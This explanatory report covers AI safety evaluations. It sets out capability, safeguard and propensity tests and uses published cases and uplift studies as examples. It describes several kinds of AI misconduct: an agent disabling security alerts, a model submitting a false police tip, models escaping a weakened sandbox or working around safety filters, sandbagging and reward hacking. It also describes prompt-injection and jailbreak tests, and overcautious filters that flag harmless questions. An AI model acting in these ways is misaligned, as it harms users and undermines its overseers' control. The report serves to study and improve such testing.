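# Safety evaluations for AI models: testing capability, safeguards and unprompted harmful behaviour

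## What a safety evaluation is and the three questions it can ask

A safety evaluation is a test that gives evidence about how much harm an AI model could do, or could help someone else do. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and produce more text, and they increasingly run software, browse the web and write code on a user's behalf. Developers run safety evaluations before and after they release a model, and outside organisations and government institutes run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. Developers publish many of the results in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that often comes with its release.

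NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as giving a system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses. The basic procedure is simple, and most of the difficulty is in working out what the responses are evidence for. If a model produces no working computer virus in a test, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and refuse. In the second case, the tester has learned something about the model's refusals but nothing about what it would produce for someone who got round them.

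### The parts of a test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could break into a company's computers. The tester needs a *model*, meaning an exact version and configuration, since switching off a filter can change the result. The tester also needs a *task*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task in its engineering guidance as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Here the input might be a practice network of a dozen machines with a file hidden on one of them, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the file.

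A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a *harness* to carry its commands to the practice network and bring back the results. The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control logic through which the model carries out the task. The tester also sets a *budget*, a cap on attempts, time, money or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

Each attempt is a *trial*, and testers run several because a model's output varies between runs. The complete record of a trial, including every output, tool call and intermediate result, is its *transcript*. Each trial then gets a *score*. A short script can check whether the model retrieved the file, but a written answer needs a *judge* to read it, who may be a person but is more often another model.

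If the model gets the file in six trials out of ten, its score is six out of ten. The *claim* is what the tester concludes from that score, for instance that the model can break into small, poorly defended networks with these tools and this budget. The claim covers more than the test measured. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many available measures are proxies for the real risk. Nobody carries out a biological attack to test a model, so testers might instead measure whether the model shortens the time it takes to plan one.

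To judge the risk from the proxy, evaluators need a *threat model*, a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. A success rate of six in ten is alarming if the threat model is a criminal who can try a hundred times unnoticed, but less alarming if one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

The score itself can also be misleading. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on outside testing of frontier models, warns of several ways this can happen. In *reward hacking*, the model gets credit through a shortcut that the task's designer did not intend. In *sandbagging*, it underperforms on purpose. Sandbagging generally occurs together with *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

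### Refusals, safeguards and agents

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns much of what the writing contains, including some dangerous information, and has no particular tendency to withhold it. In a second phase, trainers shape the model's behaviour by showing it examples of good responses, or scoring the responses it gives, and adjusting it to make better responses more likely. For example, if trainers score refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent higher than explaining it, the model learns to refuse.

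Some developers write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. It also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match that description.

This kind of training changes what a model tends to do but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. Because the knowledge remains, an input called a *jailbreak* can get the model to give help its safeguards should block, and a *universal jailbreak* can do so across many requests. For the same reason, testers who want to measure underlying ability use a *helpful-only model*, a version without trained refusals or other safeguards.

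*Safeguards* here means everything that limits harmful use of a model: its trained refusals and the filters, monitoring and access rules that a developer builds around it. Filters can flag harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put strict filters around the model and sent flagged requests to a weaker one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" initially triggered them.

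*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation right after it replies. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Evaluation is harder when the model is an *agent*, which works through a task over many steps and acts on things outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's playbook, testers used to treat models like chatbots, asking questions and judging the answers. A chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only if a person acts on it, but an agent can do damage directly, even during a test. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that agents under evaluation re-plan, retry, use tools and delegate work, and that they can harm organisations that do not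 train, test or host the model.

### The three questions

**Can the model do a harmful task?** A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do a harmful task when helped to perform at its best. This is like asking whether a locksmith can open a particular lock. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that refuses, or lacks the tools it needs, has not tried in this sense, so its failure does not show that it lacks the capability. Drawing out a capability or behaviour during a test is called *elicitation*.

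**Do the protections stop people from getting that help?** A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether the protections around a model stop a given kind of attacker from getting harmful help. Suppose the locksmith's firm asks customers to prove that they live at the address. To test the rule, someone without proof phones and tries to persuade the firm to help anyway. The kind of attacker matters because a filter that stops a bored teenager may not stop an expert who can spend a month trying.

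**Does the model do harm when nobody asked for any?** A *propensity evaluation* tests whether, and how often, a model acts harmfully without being asked to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists failures the company looks for in agents, including bypassing an explicit denial, concealing an obstacle from the user, exposing sensitive data and taking destructive actions. It also mentions a real case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. This looks more like a misreading than malice, but the definition includes harmful actions regardless of motive.

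An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model carried out most of the operation on its own. So the model had the ability, and the safeguards did not stop these attackers in time. But the model was doing what its users told it to, so the campaign gives no evidence about whether it would ever attack a company unasked.

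The other case involves a much weaker model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other actions, Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune covered one such incident in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Filling in a web form takes very little ability, so a capability evaluation for hacking or weapons work could have found nothing to worry about in this model. A perfect jailbreak defence would not have helped either, because there was no attacker.

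A developer can also choose to release the same model with different safeguards. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A measurement of the underlying model's ability therefore holds for both products, but a safeguard result for Fable can't be carried over to Mythos.

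The remedies also differ. According to NPR, developers respond to a dangerous ability by making the system refuse certain tasks for the general public, and to bad behaviour by disclosing it or delaying the release.

### How the distinction developed

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an influential early scheme for evaluating the risk of extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test whether a model is able to cause such harm, and *alignment evaluations*, which test whether it has the propensity to. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. To deploy such a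 model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about its behaviour.

This scheme had no separate category for safeguards. Its list of behaviours for alignment evaluations to examine included power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, and whether the model resists malicious users seeking its dangerous capabilities. Including the last of these is reasonable when the model's own refusal is the main safeguard, but it fits badly when a separate filter does much of the blocking, because a filter's failure to catch a request isn't a propensity of the model.

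The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, instead separates tests by whether guardrails are in place. *Maximal capability evaluations* look for the upper bound of a harmful ability before the developer adds guardrails, using every available tool, including further training of the model. *Safeguard evaluations* measure how much of that ability remains accessible after they are added.

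The taxonomy also includes the *uplift study*, a trial that compares what people achieve with and without a model. For example, two groups might attempt the same laboratory protocol, one with a model and the other with only web search. The taxonomy has no separate category for harm that nobody requested, although its general definition of safety evaluations mentions unintended harm.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still put "dangerous capability and propensity assessment" under a single heading and called the science of both nascent. But measurement of propensities lagged, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Tidler, Prunty and colleagues, 2026) identifies a technical obstacle. The standard statistical models of test performance assume that more of a capability always raises the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too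 weak. An agent with too little caution deletes files it should have kept, while one with too much asks permission at every step. Tidler and colleagues therefore model success as likely inside an "ideal band" of a propensity and less likely on either side of it. They present this as the first formal framework for measuring propensities in AI.

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, sorts the claims that evaluations test into capability, safeguard performance and comparison between models. Models can be compared on their abilities or on their safeguards, so comparison isn't a third property of a model. A footnote leaves open how outside testers should evaluate misalignment or propensity, because harness choices may affect those evaluations in ways that need more work. For example, a harness that lets a model act for longer may also change what kinds of unintended behaviour turn up.

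### One test, several names

Sources still classify safety evaluations in conflicting ways. They disagree most about tests in which someone asks a model for harmful help to see whether it complies. Shevlane and colleagues would put these tests under alignment, and the Frontier Model Forum would put them under safeguards. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) counts jailbreak-style testing as capability evaluation. CSET divides the field into tests of a model's outputs and tests of its effects in the world, and places attempts to break through guardrails in the second group.

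Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) uses "safety eval" only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not for tests of its specific capabilities. It phrases the question as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?", which includes how the model answers openly harmful requests.

| Source | Ability to do harm | Resistance to misuse | Harm nobody asked for |
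|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | dangerous capability evaluation | alignment evaluation | alignment evaluation |
| Frontier Model Forum | maximal capability evaluation | safeguard evaluation | no separate category |
| CSET | model safety evaluation | contextual safety evaluation | no separate category |
| *Safe for Whom?* | capability evaluation | capability evaluation | propensity evaluation |
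| OpenAI (playbook) | capability elicitation | safeguard performance | unresolved |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | outside "safety eval" | safety eval | safety eval |

Anthropic's usage makes some sense, because a model's answer to a harmful request is part of its behaviour, and it is natural to ask whether that behaviour was right. But it puts two different findings under one label. A model may almost never do harm in ordinary work and still give harmful answers to an expert who spends weeks trying to get past its safeguards. A reader who sees only "scored well on safety evals" can't tell whether the evaluation tested the model's ordinary behaviour or its resistance to that kind of effort.

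In this report, *safety evaluation* means any of the three kinds of test, and *capability*, *safeguard* and *propensity evaluation* keep the meanings given with the three questions. How to classify a borderline case depends on who, if anyone, is seeking harm. A test that bluntly asks for bomb-making instructions is a safeguard evaluation because the user is seeking harm, even though they don't try to trick the model. Anthropic's guidance also mentions a user who innocently asks for the right dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could injure someone. Nobody in that conversation is seeking harm, so a test of how often the model gives a dangerous answer is a propensity evaluation.

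## What each question requires of the test

Capability evaluations estimate the best a model can do, and safeguard evaluations estimate the most an attacker can get out of it. Both are maximums, whereas a propensity evaluation estimates an average. Most of the differences in how testers set up the three kinds of test follow from this distinction and from who wants the harm done. The symbols below are improvised because these quantities have no standard shared notation.

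### Three quantities

Take a task, such as retrieving the hidden file from the practice network, and a budget B. Many harnesses fit within that budget, and with each harness h the model has some success rate when no safeguards hold it back. Its capability is the highest of these rates:

C(B) = max over h of P(success | harness h, safeguards off)

The formula takes a maximum because someone who wants to cause harm will look for a good harness. If the model finds the file in 5% of trials with a bare command line and in 60% with better tools, its capability is 60%, and the 5% mostly reflects the poor tools. The formula includes a budget because nobody can test with unlimited resources. Even for upper-bound tests, the Frontier Model Forum recommends a specific threat model instead of an adversary with unlimited resources. One of its examples is someone who steals a model's *weights* (its learned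 numbers) but lacks the computing power or data to train it much further.

For safeguards, the tester first has to choose an attacker A. The attacker can try various methods, and the quantity of interest is how much harmful help the best one obtains:

L(A, B) = max over methods a of P(harmful help | method a, safeguards on)

L stands for leakage, and strong safeguards have a low L. L depends on the attacker, so the test has to match the attacker in the threat model. OpenAI warns that an attack that is too weak makes the safeguards look better than they are, while a budget that is too large can exaggerate the danger.

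Propensity is an average over situations x, each weighted by its share w(x) of real use:

R = sum over x of w(x) · P(harmful act | situation x, no request for harm)

R counts acts and ignores how bad they are, so it makes sense to calculate it separately for, say, deleting files and disabling alarms.

A result can give a different impression depending on whether it is reported as an average or a maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, includes a test in which an automated attacker hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent would process. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. For Claude Mythos 5, an extra layer of protection lowered the success rate per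 attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. That rise could be chance, but it shows that one measure can get worse while the other improves.

An average depends heavily on the situations that go into it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions.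 The two figures cover somewhat different acts, but they also rest on different weights w(x). The sandbox scenarios repeatedly put the model in a position that rarely arises in ordinary work. The monitoring figure is closer to R, although it includes only what the monitoring caught.

Testers can't try every harness or every attack, so the best result they find is normally a lower bound on C or L. (With few trials, the winning harness's score may be partly luck, which is a reason to run it again.) Poor testing therefore underestimates a model's capability or overestimates the strength of its safeguards. But an estimate of R can be too high or too low, depending on whether the test situations provoke more or less harm than real use.

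An attacker can't extract an ability that the model lacks, so L can't exceed C for the same task as long as the attacker's tools and budget are no better than the tester's. A convincingly low C therefore also answers the safeguard question for that task. It is much weaker evidence of a low R, because many harmful acts are as easy as Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip.

### What follows for the design

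| | Capability | Safeguards | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | helpful-only | the version attackers can reach | the version people use |
| Safeguard setting | off | on, as in the product | as in ordinary use |
| Who supplies the harmful aim | the tester | an attacker, real or simulated | nobody |
| Where the effort goes | helping the model succeed | getting past the protections | making situations realistic and running many of them |
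| Result | maximum | maximum for that attacker | average |

A capability test uses a helpful-only version of the model so that refusals don't lower the score. When testers can't get such a version, OpenAI wants them to report whether refusals affected the result and how many samples the refusals invalidated.

A helpful-only version, which has had its trained refusals removed, would be a poor choice for a propensity test, because removing refusals can also change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. Experts who tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on biology found that it gave over-optimistic plans and presented guessed figures as real ones. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the ordinary version too, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one.

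Whether to run a propensity test with safeguards on or off depends on what the tester wants to claim. A test with filters off measures how often the model attempts harm, while one with filters on measures how often that harm reaches the outside world. Either rate can be useful, as long as testers state which one they measured.

Safeguard results also go out of date fastest, because a new filter can quickly change L without changing C. The Frontier Model Forum recommends retesting whenever the developer trains the model further, changes the safeguards, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system.

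### One model, four scores

Suppose a developer is worried about one harmful act, breaking into a small company's network and copying a protected file. It runs four tests on the same model. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Set-up | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | no safeguards; the tester orders the break-in and keeps the best of twelve harnesses | 60% |
| Asked plainly | released version; a user requests the break-in in plain words | 1% |
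| Attacked | released version; a skilled attacker has two weeks, and the tester keeps the best method | 25% |
| Unprompted | released version; the model does routine IT jobs on such networks | 0.02% |

The model is rather good at hacking but nearly always refuses. If somebody steals the weights and trains the refusals away, the relevant number is 60%. The easiest mistake is to take the 1% as a measure of ability. A manager who did so might conclude that expensive protections would be wasted on the model.

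The 1% measures the safeguards only against a person who asks once, without any disguise, and then gives up. The skilled attacker gets the file in one attempt out of four. If that attacker can make ten independent attempts before anyone notices, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

The 25% would be a bad estimate of capability, because a filter blocked some of the attacker's attempts and the trick that got past it may have made the model work less well. The 60% would overstate the danger from the released product, because customers never get the helpful-only version.

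The 0.02% doesn't measure what hackers could do with the model, because there was no hacker in the test. Likewise, the 25% is no reason to expect that a model sent to update some printers will break into one in four networks. The unprompted rate is tiny, but the developer has to multiply it by the amount of use. Over a million such jobs, it comes to 200 break-ins that nobody requested.

### Fable and Mythos

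Anthropic's paired releases give different results from the same set of weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights and, like the later 5.2 pair, differ only in their safeguards. Fable is open to the general public, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic commits in the system card to stating which of the two each test used.

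The third version, the helpful-only one, is easy to confuse with Mythos. Anthropic's introduction to the tests describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", but this can only mean that it lacks the extra layers around the model, because Mythos keeps its trained refusals. When Anthropic tested it as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests, ten times each and without additional safeguards, it refused 90.3% of the time. A low capability score for Mythos could therefore still result from refusals rather than a lack of ability.

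In Anthropic's biology evaluations of Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered scores in expert testing, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons, so several of the published scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affects its conclusions. The summary of the catastrophic-risk findings attributes all the evaluations in its section to the final snapshot, which seems inconsistent with the later account of the biology tests.

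Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity abilities with the extra safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, in an environment without some of the browser's defences. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%). Refusals can't have hidden much ability at that success rate, so the lack of a helpful-only version matters little here. It would have mattered a lot if the score had been 20%, because refusals could then have hidden much more.

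Anthropic didn't publish the corresponding scores for Fable 5.1. Fable's filters fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in its place, so a "Fable" score would have been close to an Opus 4.8 score. For the attack tests on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic used Fable, the version most attackers would face.

Outside testers had the same problem with the previous pair. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, they couldn't test Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly, and they had to choose between two ways of scoring Fable 5. A "pure" evaluation was meant to isolate Fable's own performance, while a "practical" one included refusals and the substitute model's answers. The practical score can help a customer decide what to buy, but it can't be used to estimate C.

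Even a block of standing instructions can shift a result. Anthropic sent the 5.1 model openly harmful requests in seven languages. Without any such instructions, 94.67% of its responses were harmless. With the instructions used on the company's public chat site, the figure was 99.53%. The share of failures fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, roughly an elevenfold drop, with no change to the weights. (Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.)

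### The influence-campaign tests

Anthropic also tests whether its models could run a covert political campaign on social media. Anthropic tells the model to run a campaign lasting several weeks in a harness with several simulated platforms, where it can create accounts, post and track results. The platforms ban accounts and limit activity, so the model has to adapt. In the two scenarios, the campaign tries either to depress turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, and Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

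The scores come from helpful-only versions of the models. Anthropic introduced the current form of the test with Opus 5 in July 2026 and used it again for Mythos 5.1 in September.

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
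| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic judged that the helpful-only Opus 5 was "well below" the ability needed to run an operation autonomously, and that a person would have to direct many of the steps. The fully trained versions of both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 refused the tasks altogether. If Anthropic had tested only those versions, it would have missed the six-point increase in the voter-suppression scenario.

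The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with "Tier 2", the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. A Tier 2 model must be able to run a deceptive operation from end to end with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

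Part of its explanation is that the test appears saturated. Mythos 5.1 performed at or near the ceiling of what the simulation can measure, so the score no longer separates a model just short of the threshold from one well past it. This is a fair complaint about the test, but it gives no reason to think that the model falls short, since a model at the ceiling could be much more capable than its score indicates.

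The stronger part of the explanation is that the targets were simulated users played by Claude. A simulated user adopting an opinion is weak evidence that a person would adopt it, or would still hold it a month later. The definition of Tier 2 includes effects on real people, so no score on this test could establish that a model has reached it. A low score can still show that a model has not reached Tier 2, because a model that can't keep the accounts running won't change anyone's mind. This is why the same test could support a conclusion about Opus 5 but not about Mythos 5.1.

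The conclusion about Opus 5 also has a weakness, because C is a maximum over harnesses but Anthropic reported a median from one harness. A determined operator would use the best set-up. Anthropic gives no cut-off score with either result, but in the polarisation scenario only 2.5 points separate a model "well below" the needed ability from one in the Tier 2 range. Better elicitation might have closed some of that gap.

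The refusals by the trained versions can't settle the matter either. They belong in the "asked plainly" row of the invented example, since Anthropic gave the model an openly prohibited task. A real operator would more likely hide the purpose and ask for the work in pieces. Anthropic has a separate test closer to that, with sixteen scenarios in which a simulated user gradually reveals deceptive intent. In this kind of testing, reviewers saw Mythos 5.1 help with a campaign's legitimate messaging but decline to produce the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

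## Choosing tasks that show whether a model can do harm

Most capability evaluations use a safe stand-in for the real harm. Anthropic's influence-campaign test, for example, used simulated users. Testers have to argue, starting from the threat model, that the model's result on the stand-in is evidence about the real harm.

### From a threat model to a task

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, work through an example from cybersecurity. A decision-maker who must choose whether to allow an AI system's deployment worries that it could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The main concern is insiders, so the actor is a developer who already works at, say, a power company, and the harmful outcome is damage to the company's systems.

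The tester then lists the steps to that outcome and looks for the one where this actor would get stuck. An insider can already program and knows something about the infrastructure, so testing the model on basic coding, or on researching the target from outside, would reveal little about the danger. The insider probably can't get from their own machine to more important ones while still running malicious code. Security specialists call this *lateral movement*, and the tester should test the model on it.

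Gekker and colleagues also set a threshold. In their example, the ability counts as dangerous if the model's code moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. The tester can run the code against the security products that infrastructure operators use. Experts should agree on the threshold while they design the test, because otherwise they will argue about it after they have seen the score.

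A different actor would need a different test. A foreign hacking group may already be good at lateral movement but need help getting into the network. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to a ladder leading up to a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, materials and access, and the gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for a given actor. A state starts with most of the rungs in place, while a novice has very few. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung for both but supplies no centrifuges, so the novice is still far from the gate. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to report which human interventions and physical constraints remain after the model has helped.

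A model's ability can also matter when it helps with a task the actor can already do. Gekker and colleagues include abilities that let an attacker work on a much larger scale. For example, a fraudster who can already write one convincing email may become far more dangerous with a model that writes a million.

### Finding a safe stand-in

A test of lateral movement can use a practice network with real security software, and a test of growing a dangerous virus can use a harmless virus that takes similar laboratory work. The task has to exercise the ability in question, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

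Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find new security flaws. The tester gives the model code containing a flaw, which the model has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember the answer. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a command together with the correct contents of a file it had never opened. If the flaw is public, the model can also look it up online. Cutting off the internet prevents that but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. A newly written flaw avoids both problems but takes more work to prepare.

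Some tasks test the wrong skill. Several evaluations of hacking ability include challenges from CSAW, a student security competition, and one of those challenges is mainly about searching a maze. A model that fails it because it can't solve mazes might still be good at breaking into computers.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that testers check how well performance on a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on it. Testers would describe many tasks along the same dimensions, calculate how similar any two are, and then look for, say, an R² above 0.25 on new data. This is a low bar, since an R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Checking the prediction on similar tasks is still better than assuming it holds, although nobody can make the most important comparison, which is with actual weapon-making.

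### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies

The easiest way to gather evidence is to ask a model questions that require specialist knowledge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Human experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models had beaten the experts' biology score by up to 60%.

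A result like this shows that the model has knowledge a person would need years to acquire, but not that a novice would know what to ask or would notice a wrong answer. Multiple-choice questions show even less, because a model can get them right by guessing or eliminating the other options.

Agent tasks, in which the model does the work itself, provide the strongest evidence in cybersecurity, because a real attack also consists largely of commands to computers. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience. But these tasks take place in small, self-contained systems, and UK AISI cautions that they cover only some of the abilities relevant to real attacks.

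In biology, an agent task can only cover the part of the work done on a computer. UK AISI asked models to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The models could find the right sequences online but struggled to join them in the right order.

How to score such a partial success depends on the threat model. If the worry is a model acting alone, a design that fails at the last step counts as a failure. If the worry is a person using the model, that person might be able to do the last step, so Gekker and colleagues recommend scoring the sub-tasks separately.

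An uplift study measures what people achieve, so it comes closest to the question of whether a model makes someone more dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working without AI, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. They measure uplift as a ratio:

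U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has created a new ability. In a small study, the warning could easily be false. If each of twenty people has a 5% chance of succeeding unaided, there is a 36% chance that none of them will.

The result also depends on what the unaided group gets. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on computer-based tasks. For one long virology task, the novices received the published paper describing the underlying method, which probably left the model less room to help. Requiring the control group to find the paper would have made the test closer to a real novice's problem.

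### A written plan and a laboratory

Two studies of uplift in biology seem to disagree. In one, by UK AISI, non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recreating a virus. The group using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI grades AI-generated protocols out of ten and treats those scoring below five as infeasible because they lack at least one essential component. It also tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grading.

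Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7 figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with a model, which is 2.7 times as high. The ratio of odds is close to the ratio of probabilities only when success is rare.

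Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people do physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they made was a harmless stand-in. The researchers set goals but gave no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

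The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the models did seem to help people get further. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and that group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

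The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

But low statistical power doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, as they did for protocols, about 19 of the 77 people would have finished instead of 4. The trial was large enough to make an effect of that size implausible. If models had multiplied the odds by 2.8, the low end of UK AISI's interval, about 13 would have finished, and the trial can't quite rule that out. So models probably helped less with the whole laboratory workflow than with writing a plan, unless the difference comes from the particular people or models in each study.

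The most likely reason is that writing a plan wasn't what stopped people. A protocol exercise ends when someone hands in the document, but a person in a laboratory can discover that a plan doesn't work and spend weeks finding a better one. In the trial, the model group submitted their first requests for materials sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as the other group. For the DNA task, the models frequently produced wrong sequences, a weakness that UK AISI also found in its plasmid tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much of the difficulty was in manual technique.

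According to Transformer, UK AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a model. This is consistent with the trial, in which four people with models and five people without them completed the core tasks. Since people also succeeded without models, a success with a model doesn't show that the model was needed.

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, for example U = 5, and then test whether the data rule it out. By that standard the trial is fairly reassuring about the models it tested, because the upper limit on its ratio for the core tasks is 2.62. But a threshold of five may be too high, since a model that doubled the number of people able to make a dangerous virus would pass.

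Even a firm result would apply only to those models and that part of the process. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or acquire the materials, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

### What the expert teams said about Mythos 5.2

A trial with novices also can't show how much a model helps experts. Anthropic has two threat levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

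Anthropic ran exercises in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding technical problems. One scenario was about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other about rare earths. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said that completing the task within 16 hours would have been impossible without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

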